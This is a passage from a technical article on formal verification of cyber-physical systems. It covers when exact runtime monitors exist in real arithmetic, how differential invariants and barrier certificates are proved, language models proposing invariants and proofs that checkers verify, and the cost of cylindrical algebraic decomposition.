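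The function f(t) = sin t is zero at t = π, 2π, 3π and so on, so p₀ has infinitely many roots and must be zero. Dividing the equation by sin t and repeating the argument shows that the remaining coefficients are also zero. The same holds for cosine, which is a shifted sine.

These two arguments cover every linear system. A matrix that is not nilpotent has a nonzero eigenvalue, so from some starting states a variable follows an exponential, a sine wave, or a sine wave whose amplitude changes exponentially. None of these is semialgebraic. With a clock, x' = Ax therefore has an exact monitor if and only if A is nilpotent.

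A conservative monitor, which need only accept part of the graph, is close to useless for x' = −kx when the controller's reaction time varies. No formula of real arithmetic can describe even a small piece of the exponential curve, so for each starting value other than zero, a correct monitor can accept only finitely many durations.

There are two ways to weaken the requirement. One is to make every round last exactly T seconds, so that e^(−kT) is a constant c and x⁺ = cx is an exact monitor. This works for any linear system, as long as the plant's region imposes no further condition during the motion, but few real controllers keep time that strictly. The other is to build a tolerance into the model, as for the tank's inflow. An exact monitor is still impossible, because the edges of the permitted band follow the exponential, but a conservative one is now possible. For k = 1 and durations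 up to a tenth of a second, 1 − t + t²/2 differs from e^(−t) by less than 0.0002, so a slightly narrower band with polynomial edges fits inside the permitted one.

### Nonlinear equations that work

Linearity is not required either. The equation x' = x² is nonlinear, and its solution is the fraction x/(1 − xt). An exact monitor is

    x⁺(1 − xt⁺) = x  ∧  xt⁺ < 1  ∧  t⁺ ≥ 0

The middle condition is easy to forget. From x = 2, the state reaches 4 after a quarter of a second and goes to infinity as t approaches half a second. At one second the fraction equals −2, and without the middle condition the monitor would accept this value even though the state cannot reach it from x = 2.

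Roots are allowed too. For x' = x³ the solution is x/√(1 − 2x²t), and squaring gives a polynomial equation:

    (x⁺)²(1 − 2x²t⁺) = x²  ∧  x⁺x ≥ 0  ∧  2x²t⁺ < 1  ∧  t⁺ ≥ 0

This example shows that "solvable" has to be read broadly. In Mitsch and Platzer's derivation, the prover replaces a differential equation with an expression for its solution, after checking that the expression has the right starting value and rate of change. Arithmetic expressions in dL use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so they cannot include a square root. The derivation as they describe it therefore does not cover this equation, even though an exact monitor exists.

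A leaking tank makes the point in a more practical way. By Torricelli's law, water leaves a hole in the bottom at a rate proportional to the square root of the depth, so x' = −c√x. The square root of the level then falls at a steady rate:

    √x⁺  =  √x − ct⁺/2        (until the tank is empty)

With c = 1, a level of 9 drops to 4 in two seconds. Real arithmetic can express this drop, because √x is the number u with u ≥ 0 and u² = x. An engineer who simplifies the leak to the linear x' = −kx loses the exact monitor.

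Whether an exact monitor exists can also depend on which variables the model contains. Air resistance at high speed is roughly proportional to the square of the speed, which gives v' = −cv². Starting from speed v, the speed after time t is v/(1 + cvt), so a model of the speed alone has an exact monitor. The distance travelled is ln(1 + cvt)/c. The logarithm, like the exponential, is not semialgebraic, so a model that also includes position has no exact monitor.

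A closed-form solution is not enough for an exact monitor either, since e^(−kt) is one. Xu, Zhu and Li, in *Some decidable results on reachability of solvable systems*, define a class of nonlinear systems that extends the linear ones and show that every system in the class has a closed-form solution. Their term "solvable" therefore covers many systems that have no exact monitor with a clock.

### Leaving out the clock

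If the monitor doesn't receive the elapsed time, it only has to determine whether some duration explains the change:

    ∃t ≥ 0:  x⁺ = φ(x, t)

Leaving out the clock projects the graph of the flow along the time axis. The projection of a semialgebraic set is semialgebraic, so if an exact monitor exists with the clock, one also exists without it. An exact monitor may exist only without the clock, because a set that is not semialgebraic can have a semialgebraic projection.

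Rotation is the clearest case. The equations x' = −y and y' = x move a point around the origin at constant speed. Drawn in space with time as the third axis, the path is a helix, which no formula of real arithmetic can describe. Seen along the time axis, the helix is a circle. The rate of change of x² + y² is 2x·(−y) + 2y·x = 0, so this quantity stays constant, and within one turn the point visits the entire circle. An exact monitor is therefore

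    (x⁺)² + (y⁺)²  =  x² + y²

A similar description appears in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, which includes a procedure for turning a stationary obstacle into a circling one. The modified controller keeps its distance from the whole circle, so it never needs to calculate where on the circle the obstacle is. (The paper prints the equations as x' = −y and y' = −x. These would conserve x² − y² and move the obstacle along a hyperbola, so one sign has to change.)

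Exponential growth can disappear in the same way. For x' = x and y' = 2y, the flow multiplies x by e^t and y by e^(2t). Call the first factor s. Then the second is s², and the question becomes

    ∃s ≥ 1:  x⁺ = xs  ∧  y⁺ = ys²

This formula belongs to real arithmetic. The point moves outwards along a parabola, on which y is a constant multiple of x².

With √2 in place of 2, an exact monitor no longer exists. Starting at (1, 1), the point follows y = x^√2. If this curve were semialgebraic, some nonzero polynomial in x and y would be zero all along it. Substituting y = x^√2 turns each term into a multiple of x^(i + j√2). Because √2 is irrational, no two of these exponents are equal, so the term with the largest exponent dominates as x grows and the polynomial can't stay zero. On the parabola, y and x² are equal, so the polynomial y − x² is zero all along it.

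Measurements of a machine may not distinguish √2 from 1.4142, but an exact monitor exists for 1.4142 because it is the fraction 7071/5000. With that value, the curve from (1, 1) has the equation y^5000 = x^7071. An exact monitor can therefore exist for one model of a machine and not for another that fits the machine equally well.

Drag proportional to speed also becomes tractable. If a car coasts with x' = v and v' = −kv, then v + kx stays constant, because its rate of change is −kv + kv. For a car moving forwards, the exact monitor without a clock is

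    v⁺ + kx⁺ = v + kx  ∧  0 < v⁺ ≤ v

The monitor can't check timing, because time is not one of the variables it compares. It accepts a car that loses speed twice as fast as the model predicts, if the car also covers the matching distance in less time. The circle monitor accepts a wheel spinning at the wrong speed or even backwards. For x' = −kx alone, the exact monitor only requires x to keep its sign and not move away from zero, and k doesn't appear in it.

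Some models also need a clock. The car and the tank are safe because their controllers act at least every ε seconds, and a monitor must measure time to check this. A limit on the duration also changes the relation. If a rotation may last at most ε seconds, the point reaches only an arc, whose end depends on the sine and cosine of ε. For a fixed ε these are two numbers, but if ε is a symbol, as in the general proofs about the car, a formula would have to express the cosine as a function of ε, which is impossible in real arithmetic.

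In the following table, k and c are positive constants, and the motion may last for any length of time.

| Equations | State after time t | Exact monitor with a clock | Exact monitor without a clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| x' = v, v' = a, a constant | x + vt + at²/2 and v + at | yes | yes: (v⁺)² − v² = 2a(x⁺ − x), with conditions on the direction |
| x' = x² | x/(1 − xt) | yes | yes: x keeps its sign and does not decrease |
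| x' = x³ | x/√(1 − 2x²t) | yes | yes: x keeps its sign and does not move towards zero |
| x' = −c√x | (√x − ct/2)² until empty | yes | yes: the level does not rise or become negative |
| v' = −cv², v > 0 | v/(1 + cvt) | yes | yes: v stays positive and does not increase |
| the same with x' = v | x + ln(1 + cvt)/c in addition | no | no |
| x' = −kx | xe^(−kt) | no | yes: x keeps its sign and does not move away from zero |
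| x' = v, v' = −kv | x + v(1 − e^(−kt))/k and ve^(−kt) | no | yes: v + kx is constant, with conditions on v |
| x' = −y, y' = x | rotation by the angle t | no | yes: x² + y² is constant |
| x' = x, y' = 2y | xe^t and ye^(2t) | no | yes: motion outwards along a parabola |
| x' = x, y' = √2·y | xe^t and ye^(√2·t) | no | no |

When x = 0, the solution of x' = x² or x' = x³ stays at zero, so the monitor without a clock accepts only x⁺ = 0.

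### Three families of linear systems

The trick of replacing an exponential by a new variable applies to whole classes of systems. Lafferriere, Pappas and Yovine identified three such classes in work they published in 2001. Their question was which states a system can reach from a given set of starting states, and the answer leaves the duration open, just like a monitor without a clock. Lafferriere, Pappas and colleagues, in *Parameter Synthesis in Robot Motion Planning Using Symbolic Reachability Computations*, give the conditions in full. The equations have the form x' = Ax + Bu, where u is an input that varies with time and A has rational entries. The set of reachable states is computable in three cases:

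- A is nilpotent, and the inputs are polynomials in t.
- A is diagonalizable with rational eigenvalues, and the inputs are sums of exponentials e^(μt), where no μ is an eigenvalue of A.
- A is diagonalizable with eigenvalues of the form ir, where r is rational and i is the imaginary unit, and the inputs are sums of sines and cosines whose frequencies do not occur in A.

A matrix is diagonalizable if a change of coordinates splits its linear system into separate equations, one for each eigenvalue. The coefficients in the inputs may be unknown, as long as a formula of real arithmetic constrains them.

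The solutions in the first family are already polynomials. In the second, the coefficients of t in the exponents can be written as fractions with a common denominator q. Every exponential is then a power of s = e^(t/q), so s replaces t in the formula, with the condition s ≥ 1. In the third, the sine and cosine of t/q become two variables whose squares add up to 1, and all the other sines and cosines are polynomials in these two.

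The method depends on the restriction to rational numbers. This restriction excludes the √2 example from the second family and, for instance, two pendulums with frequencies 1 and √2 from the third. The pendulums' joint motion never repeats exactly. Over time it comes arbitrarily close to every combination of positions in their swings without passing through all of them, so the set of states it reaches is not semialgebraic.

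The conditions on the inputs exclude resonance. If x' = x + e^t, the input grows at the system's own rate, and the solution starting from x is (x + t)e^t. Because this contains both t and e^t, replacing e^t with s no longer eliminates t. Similarly, pushing a swing at its natural frequency makes its amplitude grow in proportion to t.

Applied to monitors, the theorem shows that the first family has an exact monitor with or without a clock. The other two families have one only without a clock, except in trivial systems where nothing moves. The theorem also extends to hybrid systems with a fixed, finite number of switches, which suits a monitor for a single round.

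Lafferriere and Pappas's paper applies the first family to a robot that must travel from the point (1, 1) to (4, 4), starting and ending at rest. Its acceleration in each direction is a quadratic polynomial in time with three unknown coefficients, so its position is a polynomial of degree four. Without obstacles, the program Redlog eliminated the quantifiers and produced a formula for suitable coefficients. With a round obstacle of radius 1 at (2, 2), the problem involved polynomials of degree eight. An exact formula for the coefficients still exists in this case, but neither Redlog nor a second program, Qepcad, could compute it. Lafferriere and colleagues got around this by having the robot pass through intermediate points next to the obstacle.

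Conversely, an algorithm may be able to answer a safety question even when no exact monitor exists. Gan, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Decidability of the Reachability for a Family of Linear Vector Fields*, extend the second family to real eigenvalues, including irrational ones. In one of their examples, the system has eigenvalues √2, −√2 and −1 and starts somewhere in the unit ball, and the question is whether it can reach a given half-space. They note that such problems no longer reduce to Tarski's real arithmetic, so their procedure works in a larger theory that contains exponentials of time. The procedure can answer yes or no before the machine is switched on, but it does not produce a polynomial formula for checking measurements.

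### Learning equations that have a monitor

All of this assumes that somebody has written down the equations. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* contains a procedure named "Learn Linear Dynamics" that derives them from data, without an initial model. It takes records of earlier runs and the desired safety condition, and returns differential equations consistent with the records, a controller, initial conditions under which the controller is safe, and a proof script that KeYmaera X can check. Chapter 9 of Fulton's thesis describes the mechanism.

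The procedure works only for equations whose solutions lie in a decidable fragment of real arithmetic, which the paper describes as a subset of linear equations. If the model has a clock and the monitor must be exact, the definability argument shows that this subset can include at most the nilpotent systems with inputs that are constant or polynomial in time.

An unrestricted fit to noisy data would almost never give a system in this subset, because the eigenvalues of a nilpotent matrix are all exactly zero. Suppose the true equations are x' = v and v' = 0, and the fit returns v' = −0.001x. The fitted model is a very weak spring, whose solution is a sine wave with a period of about 200 seconds. On records a few seconds long, the two models are practically indistinguishable, but only the first has an exact monitor with a clock. A learning procedure therefore has to restrict the form of the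 equations before fitting their coefficients.

In this method, exactness also matters for safety. The learning algorithm starts with several candidate models, takes only actions that are safe under all the remaining ones, and discards a model whenever its monitor rejects an observed transition. The safety theorem assumes that one candidate is accurate, and its proof relies on that candidate's monitor accepting every transition of the real system, so that the candidate is never discarded. The paper's definition of a model monitor does not guarantee this, because it also allows conservative monitors. A false alarm from a conservative monitor could remove the one accurate model, and the safety guarantee would no longer hold. An exact monitor prevents this because it raises no false alarms.

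### The controller monitor is not affected

None of these restrictions apply to the controller monitor, because no time passes between the two states it compares. A controller program that has no inner loops and uses only polynomial expressions always has an exact monitor, whatever differential equations follow it.

Fulton and Platzer write out both monitors for a car that must stop before an obstacle while a bounded disturbance d changes its acceleration. For a decision to accelerate at rate A, the central part of the model monitor is the solution of the equations:

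    p⁺ = p + vt + (A + d)t²/2  ∧  v⁺ = v + (A + d)t  ∧  v⁺ ≥ 0

The controller monitor instead checks that the new acceleration is A, that the disturbance is within its bounds, that the controller has changed nothing it shouldn't, and that the car could still stop in time after accelerating for a full reaction time T. This last condition also contains a quadratic expression in T, but only as a safety margin, so it does not have to describe where the car will actually be.

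Adding air drag changes the dynamics to v' = a + d − kv. Both equations in the model monitor are then wrong. The correct ones contain e^(−kt), so no exact replacement exists in real arithmetic as long as the clock is recorded. The controller monitor can stay unchanged, because a car with drag is never faster or further along than the same car without it, and the old margin is still sufficient. Proving this requires comparing the two motions instead of solving the equations, but once the proof is done, the same few checks filter a neural network's commands exactly.

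## What can be proved when the equations have no usable solution?

The speed of a car with air drag follows an exponential, which real arithmetic cannot express. A safety proof needs only a boundary that the car never crosses, not that formula. The differential equations give the direction of motion at every point on the boundary without being solved. Platzer and Tan (2018), in *Differential Equation Axiomatization*, compare this reasoning with the use of loop invariants.

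### Differential invariants and cuts

Take a point that rotates around the origin according to x' = −y and y' = x. It starts somewhere on the circle of radius 1, and there is a wall just beyond x = 1. The claim is that the point never hits the wall:

    x² + y² = 1  →  [{x' = −y, y' = x}] x ≤ 1

The solution consists of sines and cosines, but the proof doesn't use them. It uses only the fact behind the circle monitor, that x² + y² changes at the rate 2x · (−y) + 2y · x = 0. The point therefore stays on its circle.

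A differential invariant is a condition that can be proved to persist without solving the equations. The condition p = 0 persists if p is zero at the start and its rate of change along the equations, called the Lie derivative, is always zero. The condition p ≥ 0 persists if p is not negative at the start and its Lie derivative is never negative. If the equations and p are polynomial, the Lie derivative is also polynomial, so checking these conditions requires only real arithmetic.

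The safety condition x ≤ 1 is not an invariant by itself. Since x changes at rate −y, it grows in the lower half of the plane, so a point starting at (1, −0.5) satisfies the condition but violates it immediately afterwards. The proof therefore establishes x² + y² = 1 first, then adds it as a constraint on the region that the motion may not leave, a step called a differential cut. The cut excludes no motion, because the point never leaves the circle. The condition x ≤ 1 now follows from the region alone, since x² = 1 − y² cannot exceed 1. Proving the condition this way, without the differential equations, is called differential weakening.

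Cuts can build on one another. Suppose a robot drives at constant speed v along a circular arc. Its position is (x, y), its direction is a vector (p, q) of length 1, and it turns at rate ω:

    x' = vp,   y' = vq,   p' = −ωq,   q' = ωp,   t' = 1

The robot can move at most vt to the right in t seconds, but its position depends on the sine of ωt, so substituting the solution gives a formula outside real arithmetic. Two cuts prove the bound without the solution. The first is p² + q² = 1, which follows from the same calculation as for the rotating point and implies p ≤ 1. The second is x ≤ x₀ + vt, where x₀ is the starting position. The left side grows at rate vp and the right side at rate v, so the inequality keeps holding as long as p ≤ 1. Without the first cut, p could be any number, and the second cut could not be proved.

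Some true statements need yet another technique. A coasting car with v' = −kv never comes to a complete stop, so v > 0 should be an invariant. But v falls at all times, so its rate of change is negative and the rule does not apply. Platzer and Tan add a variable that exists only in the proof, a differential ghost. Let w' = (k/2)w, and choose the starting value of w so that vw² = 1. Then vw² changes at the rate

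    −kv · w² + v · 2w · (k/2)w  =  0

As v shrinks, the ghost w grows so that vw² stays at 1. Since w² cannot be negative, v must stay positive. The equation for w has to be linear in w, because otherwise w might go to infinity in finite time and end the motion early.

### What dL can decide

Platzer and Tan proved that these techniques are complete once dL also has axioms for the existence and uniqueness of solutions and for a kind of induction over continuous time. For polynomial differential equations and any condition in real arithmetic, dL can then prove either that the condition is an invariant or that it is not. Platzer and Tan acknowledge that complete procedures for this task already existed. Their contribution was to derive the answer from a short list of axioms, which suits a prover with a small trusted core.

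To decide whether an equation p = 0 is an invariant of a motion without a restricted region, one differentiates p repeatedly along the differential equations. Eventually a derivative, say the Nth, is a combination of p and the earlier derivatives with polynomial coefficients. If p and its first N − 1 derivatives are zero in some state, all higher derivatives are then zero there too, and p stays zero because the solution is a power series in time. Conversely, if p stays zero, so do all its derivatives. The condition p = 0 is therefore an invariant exactly when it implies that the first N − 1 derivatives are zero, which Tarski's procedure can decide. For an inequality p ≥ 0, the critical states are those where p is zero, and the sign of the first nonzero derivative there determines whether p is about to rise or fall.

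*Differential Equation Invariance Axiomatization* (Platzer and Tan, 2019) extends the result to conditions that contain exponentials, sines and cosines. Questions about invariants still reduce to arithmetic, but this arithmetic is undecidable when it includes sines and cosines.

### Why this does not decide safety

A safety proof needs an invariant that contains all starting states and no unsafe ones, but the decision procedure only checks proposed invariants and doesn't find them. For the rotating point, x ≤ 1 fails this check even though the system is safe. Platzer and Tan say the remaining practical challenge is finding a suitable invariant.

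In principle, a program could do the searching. It could fix a degree, leave the coefficients of the polynomials open, and use quantifier elimination to find out whether any choice of coefficients works. By trying ever higher degrees, it would eventually find an invariant if real arithmetic can express one. If not, it would run forever, and this can happen even when the system is safe. Consider

    t' = 1,   x' = (1 − 2t)x

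with the starting state t = 0 and x = 1, and call a state unsafe if t = 1 and x ≠ 1. The solution is x = e^(t − t²), which returns to 1 exactly at t = 1, so the system is safe. Any invariant that proves this must contain the whole curve. Between t = 0 and t = 1 it can contain nothing else, because every other state there would arrive at t = 1 with a value different from 1. But the curve is not semialgebraic, by the same argument as for e^(−kt), so no invariant in real arithmetic exists.

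If exponentials are allowed, the equation x = e^(t − t²) is the missing invariant. The difference p between its two sides changes at the rate (1 − 2t)p, and a quantity whose rate of change is a polynomial multiple of itself stays at zero once it reaches zero. The example is contrived because it requires x to hit a value exactly. With a small tolerance around 1, an invariant bounded by polynomials would work.

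### The ground robot

Invariants work well for safety proofs but badly for exact monitors, as a case study in the 2016 ModelPlex article illustrates. Mitsch and Platzer derived monitors for five models, and only one, a ground robot that must avoid collisions, has non-solvable equations. That model has 14 dimensions, counting variables and constants, and its safety proof took 3,350 steps in 225 branches, compared with 969 steps for a cruise control with solvable equations.

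KeYmaera X derived a controller monitor for the robot without human help. The monitor contains 108 operators, and the faster of two methods produced it in 23 seconds. The evaluation lists no model monitor for the robot, but this alone does not show that one is impossible. The European train control system also has only a controller monitor listed, even though its equations are solvable. KeYmaera X was also at an early stage and could not yet handle arbitrary differential equations in this kind of derivation.

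The main obstacle is logical, because a safety proof covers every run, while a model monitor must establish that some run leads from one measurement to the next. An invariant holds for every run, so a pair of measurements that violates it cannot come from the model, but satisfying it does not show that the pair does. For the robot on its arc, a robot that stands still satisfies both p² + q² = 1 and x ≤ x₀ + vt, although no run with v > 0 produces that behavior.

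### Monitoring a looser model

KeYmaera X gets round the obstacle by changing the model. In its implementation of Mitsch and Platzer's method, the function createNonlinearModelApprox takes a model with its safety proof and replaces the differential equations with their region and the differential invariants from the proof. For the robot on its arc, with cuts for all four directions, the new plant amounts to

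    x, y, p, q, t := ∗;
    ?(p² + q² = 1 ∧ |x − x₀| ≤ vt ∧ |y − y₀| ≤ vt ∧ 0 ≤ t ≤ ε)

The robot may jump to any state that passes the test. This plant contains no differential equations, so the monitor is the test with the measured values filled in.

The looser model is still safe if the original proof established its cuts and then finished by weakening, because the weakening step uses only the region and the cuts, which both models share. The function also returns a proof script for the new model, built from the original proof, that KeYmaera X can check. If the original proof used the equations in some other way, for example by solving them in one branch, the new model may lack a fact that safety depends on. The proof then fails until someone adds that fact as a further cut.

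The new monitor raises no additional false alarms, because every motion of the original plant satisfies the invariants. The price is that it also accepts motions that the original equations exclude. Suppose the robot starts at the origin facing right, with a speed of 1 metre per second and a turning rate of 1 radian per second. After one second it should be at (0.84, 0.46). The monitor accepts this position and rejects (1.2, 0), but it also accepts all of these:

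- (0, 0), where the wheels are stuck
- (0.84, −0.46), where the robot has turned the wrong way
- (1, 1), which is 1.41 metres away and therefore out of reach

None of these departures affects the proved property, because the proof also holds for the looser model. But a steering fault can go unnoticed until the robot violates one of the listed facts. Any property that depends on the actual equations, such as arriving at a destination, is no longer guaranteed.

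More cuts make the monitor stricter. Both vp + ωy and vq − ωx stay constant on the arc, which can be shown by a calculation like the one for x² + y². Adding these two equations makes the monitor reject the robot that turned the wrong way, because the position must lie on the correct circle and the direction must match it. The timing check is still loose, so a robot that is already at (1, 1) and facing up after one second passes, although the model takes 1.57 seconds to get there. Some looseness is unavoidable because a rotation with a clock has no exact monitor.

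This looseness is safe for the learning method that starts with several candidate models. Each candidate's monitor accepts everything that candidate's equations allow, so the method never discards the accurate candidate, though it may take longer to discard the wrong ones.

### Series bounds and differential inequalities

The invariants in such a monitor can be as tight as the proof makes them. For the coasting car, each cut helps to prove the next. Since v is positive, −kv is negative, and the speed never exceeds its starting value v₀. It therefore falls at a rate of at most kv₀, which gives v ≥ v₀(1 − kt). This lower bound on the speed is also a lower bound on the drag, which gives an improved upper bound:

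    v₀(1 − kt)  ≤  v  ≤  v₀(1 − kt + k²t²/2)

These are the first terms of the exponential series, and more cuts add more terms.

A differential inequality is cruder. Instead of v' = −kv, the model only contains v' ≤ 0, from which v ≤ v₀ follows directly. For a car that starts at 20 metres per second, with k = 0.1 per second, the two methods compare as follows:

| Time | Actual speed | Series bounds | Bound from v' ≤ 0 |
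|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 19.801 | 19.800 to 19.801 | at most 20 |
| 10 s | 7.36 | 0 to 10 | at most 20 |
| 30 s | 1.00 | −40 to 50 | at most 20 |

The series is almost exact over a controller's reaction time, but over half a minute it is useless and the crude bound is better. The series also requires the correct equation and the value of k, while v' ≤ 0 holds for any kind of drag. Series bounds therefore suit a monitor that should detect small deviations within one short round, while differential inequalities suit imprecisely known forces and motions of unlimited duration.

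In dL, differential inequalities need some preparation because the rule that inserts a solution does not apply to them. *A Real-Analytic Approach to Differential-Algebraic Dynamic Logic* (Hellwig and Platzer, 2025) extends the logic so that any formula of real arithmetic can relate a variable to its rate of change. A model can then contain x' ≤ f(x), a disturbance w that varies between two bounds, or a square root, as in Torricelli's law for the leaking tank. Motions in this logic are smooth enough to be written as power series, so a disturbance that jumps requires an explicit discrete switch.

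### Automatic search for invariants

Pegasus is a tool that searches automatically for differential invariants and passes them to KeYmaera X for checking. Its search can be unrestricted because KeYmaera X rejects wrong suggestions. Cordwell, Mitsch and colleagues describe several search strategies in *Towards Scalability of Cyber-Physical Systems Verification*. One looks for first integrals, which are quantities that stay constant, such as x² + y² under rotation. Another looks for barrier certificates, which are functions B that are at most zero in all starting states, positive in all unsafe states, and decreasing wherever they equal zero. The system can therefore cross the boundary B = 0 only into the region where B is negative, which contains no unsafe states. Cordwell and colleagues tested Pegasus on 60 new problems from the literature, with between 2 and 16 variables, and Pegasus left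 some of them unsolved.

A barrier certificate B is much easier to check than to find. *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* (Ren and Zhao, 2026) explains why for a common numerical method. The method requires the rate of change of B to be less than λB for some polynomial λ, which ensures that B decreases wherever it is zero. If both B and λ are unknown, their product makes the problem NP-hard. If B is given, only λ is unknown, so the problem is convex and standard solvers handle it efficiently.

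Ren and Zhao therefore trained a language model to guess the barrier B. Real examples are scarce, so they made their own by choosing a random polynomial B and then constructing equations for which it is a valid barrier. One part of the constructed motion goes straight downhill on B and another follows its level curves, so B never increases. They report a speed-up of several orders of magnitude over traditional numerical methods.

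### Language models that propose invariants and proofs

General-purpose language models can also supply the guesses. *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 systems with up to eight variables, 68 of which require a controller as well as a barrier certificate. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41 of the 100 with a single prompt, and 90 when it could look up similar solved problems and revise its proposals after failed checks. With the same help, ChatGPT-4o went from 17 to 46. The checking program could replace functions such as sines with Taylor polynomials where its solvers required this, so some of the successes may apply only to the approximated equations.

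*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) allows no such approximations. Its benchmark has 105 problems, some about safety and others about stability. The stability problems call for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that decreases until the system comes to rest. A language model proposes the function, and two kinds of checker examine it. SMT solvers search for a counterexample and can show that none exists. Lean, a general-purpose proof assistant, checks a proof that a language model writes. The full system solved 81 problems, compared with 63 when the model had only one attempt, 57 with SMT solvers alone and 60 with Lean alone. On 51 problems that existing tools could also attempt, it solved 40. Those tools, some of which train a neural network as the certificate, together solved 19 by their own standards and 11 under the exact conditions.

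Lean helps most when a system contains functions, such as the cosine, that real arithmetic does not cover. Cao and colleagues rechecked the 81 successful certificates with each method separately. SMT solvers confirmed all 41 for polynomial systems, in less than two seconds on average, but only 18 of the 40 for other systems. Lean confirmed 34 of those 40, taking about ten minutes each. One of the systems contains cos x₁ and has the unit circle as its fence. An SMT solver timed out trying to prove that the motion always crosses the circle inwards, but the language model's third attempt at a Lean proof succeeded. The proof uses only one fact about the cosine, that 1 + cos x₁ is never negative, and estimates the rest with polynomials. Lean can express any such proof, but no algorithm is guaranteed to find it.

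Complete hybrid systems are harder because they also need loop invariants and a proof that connects all the parts. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write proofs for KeYmaera X. The model proposes a proof script, KeYmaera X runs it, and the model summarizes what went wrong before trying again. This produced proofs for all five case studies, none of which KeYmaera X's own automation could solve. When the model received the full list of earlier attempts instead of a summary, it proved only two. In one case study, a chemical reaction, the solution of the equations lies outside real arithmetic. Another, a cooling system for a nuclear power plant, had taken a human expert three days, while GPT-5 needed 47 minutes and about seven dollars in one set of runs.

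The predator-prey problem shows what kind of idea the model has to find. With x as the number of prey and y as the number of predators, the equations are

    x' = ax − bxy,   y' = dxy − gy

A forest department must keep the prey and predator populations above their minimums. It can release animals from time to time, but it does not know how long the wait until the next opportunity will be. Both populations' rates of change are zero when x = g/d and y = a/b. If the department releases g/d − x prey and a/b − y predators, the populations reach these values and stay there, however long the wait. GPT-5's proof uses these release numbers and the loop invariant that each population is between its minimum and its equilibrium value, inclusive. The first four attempts cost $12 and failed, and the next four found a 49-line proof for another $3.60.

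Kabra and colleagues also asked for the control strategy and the starting conditions under which it works. GPT-5 found a verified strategy in four of the five cases, with a budget of ten dollars per case. Stronger models have since appeared, so these rates are better read as a lower bound on what models can now achieve.

Language models thus take over the search for invariants, which Platzer and Tan's theorem leaves open and which until recently required an expert or a heuristic that happened to work. The guarantee does not depend on the model's reliability, because KeYmaera X, Lean or a solver checks every proposal. These checkers must still do the arithmetic, however clever the invariant is. A failed search does not establish that a system is unsafe. Cao and colleagues' method left 24 problems unsolved, and in each case the system may be unsafe, its certificate may be hard to find, or no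 certificate may exist in the language of the search.

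## How expensive is real arithmetic when it does apply?

Checking a finished monitor takes little computation, because the computer fills in the measured values and works through the formula once. The number of operations is proportional to the formula's length. Deciding whether a formula of real arithmetic holds for all values is doubly exponential in the worst case, as Mitsch and Platzer point out, and so is quantifier elimination. A doubly exponential quantity grows like 2^(2ⁿ), which is 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 for n from 1 to 4. Engineers run these procedures before they switch the machine on, so the computation never delays the controller, but it limits which models they can verify.

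### Eliminating time by hand

Suppose a car with constant acceleration a must not cross the line at m during the next ε seconds:

    ∀t (0 ≤ t ≤ ε  →  x + vt + at²/2 ≤ m)

To eliminate t, we need the largest value that the position reaches in this interval.

If a ≥ 0, the position follows a straight line or an upward-opening parabola, which is highest at one of its ends. Two comparisons, at t = 0 and t = ε, are then enough. If a < 0, the parabola opens downwards and peaks at t = −v/a. This peak lies strictly inside the interval exactly when v > 0 and v + aε < 0. The position there is x − v²/(2a), which is at most m if and only if v² ≤ −2a(m − x). If the peak lies elsewhere, the ends decide again. Together, the cases give

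    x ≤ m  ∧  x + vε + aε²/2 ≤ m  ∧
    (a < 0 ∧ v > 0 ∧ v + aε < 0  →  v² ≤ −2a(m − x))

The second line matters because a car can be safe at both ends of the interval and unsafe in between. Suppose a car is 39 metres before a line it must not cross, with a speed of 20 metres per second, an acceleration of −5 and ε = 10. After four seconds it has travelled 40 metres and is over the line. The formula lets the car roll backwards, so after ten seconds it is 50 metres behind its starting point, and a check of only the two ends would miss the crossing.

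This elimination relied on the shape of a parabola. A general algorithm must work without such facts, for any number of polynomials of any degree.

### Cylindrical algebraic decomposition

Tarski's original algorithm is impractical because no finite tower of exponents bounds its running time, as *Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition in Macaulay2* (2025) recounts. In 1975 George Collins introduced a much faster method, cylindrical algebraic decomposition. It divides space into finitely many cells so that each polynomial in the formula stays positive, negative or zero throughout a cell. The formula therefore can't change between true and false within a cell, so testing it at one point shows whether it is true throughout the cell.

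Consider a car that brakes at 2 metres per second squared, with a distance d = m − x to the line. It stays behind the line if

    t² − vt + d ≥ 0    for all t ≥ 0

The polynomials are t² − vt + d and t, and the aim is a condition on d and v alone.

The first phase, projection, removes one variable at a time. To remove t, the algorithm finds where in the (d, v) plane the pattern of roots along the t-axis can change. The two roots of t² − vt + d merge where its discriminant v² − 4d is zero, and a root passes through t = 0 where d = 0. The polynomials v² − 4d and d therefore replace the original two. The algorithm removes v in the same way. The roots of v² − 4d, ±2√d, merge at d = 0, so only the polynomial d remains.

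The second phase, lifting, rebuilds the space from the bottom up:

- The root d = 0 splits the d-axis into three cells: negative, zero and positive.
- Above each of these cells, the algorithm inserts a sample value into v² − 4d. For d = −1 the result has no real root, for d = 0 it has one, and for d = 1 it has two. This gives 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 cells in the plane.
- Above each of the nine cells, it inserts a sample point into the two original polynomials and splits the t-axis at their roots. This gives 47 cells in space.

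For each of the nine cells in the plane, the algorithm then checks whether the inequality holds in all the cells above it where t ≥ 0. It does for six of them, and together they form the set

    d ≥ 0  ∧  (v ≤ 0  ∨  v² ≤ 4d)

For a car moving forwards, this is the familiar invariant v² ≤ 2B(m − x) with B = 2.

### What each extra variable costs

England, Bradford and Davenport (2019), in *Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition with Equational Constraints*, derive an explicit bound on the number of cells. For k polynomials in n variables, with degree at most q in each variable, its dominant term is

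    (2q)^(2ⁿ − 1) · k^(2ⁿ − 1) · 2^(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1)

For two polynomials of degree two, this comes to:

| Variables | Dominant term of the bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 17 million |
| 4 | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| 5 | 3.2 × 10³² |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10⁶⁶ |

Each extra variable squares the number and then multiplies it by 16. With 14 variables, one for each dimension of the ground robot's model, the number has more than 17,000 digits. This growth comes from projection, which compares the polynomials in pairs. Each projection roughly squares the number of polynomials and can turn degree q into degree 2q². Starting from degree 2, three projections can raise the degree to 8, then 128, then 32,768.

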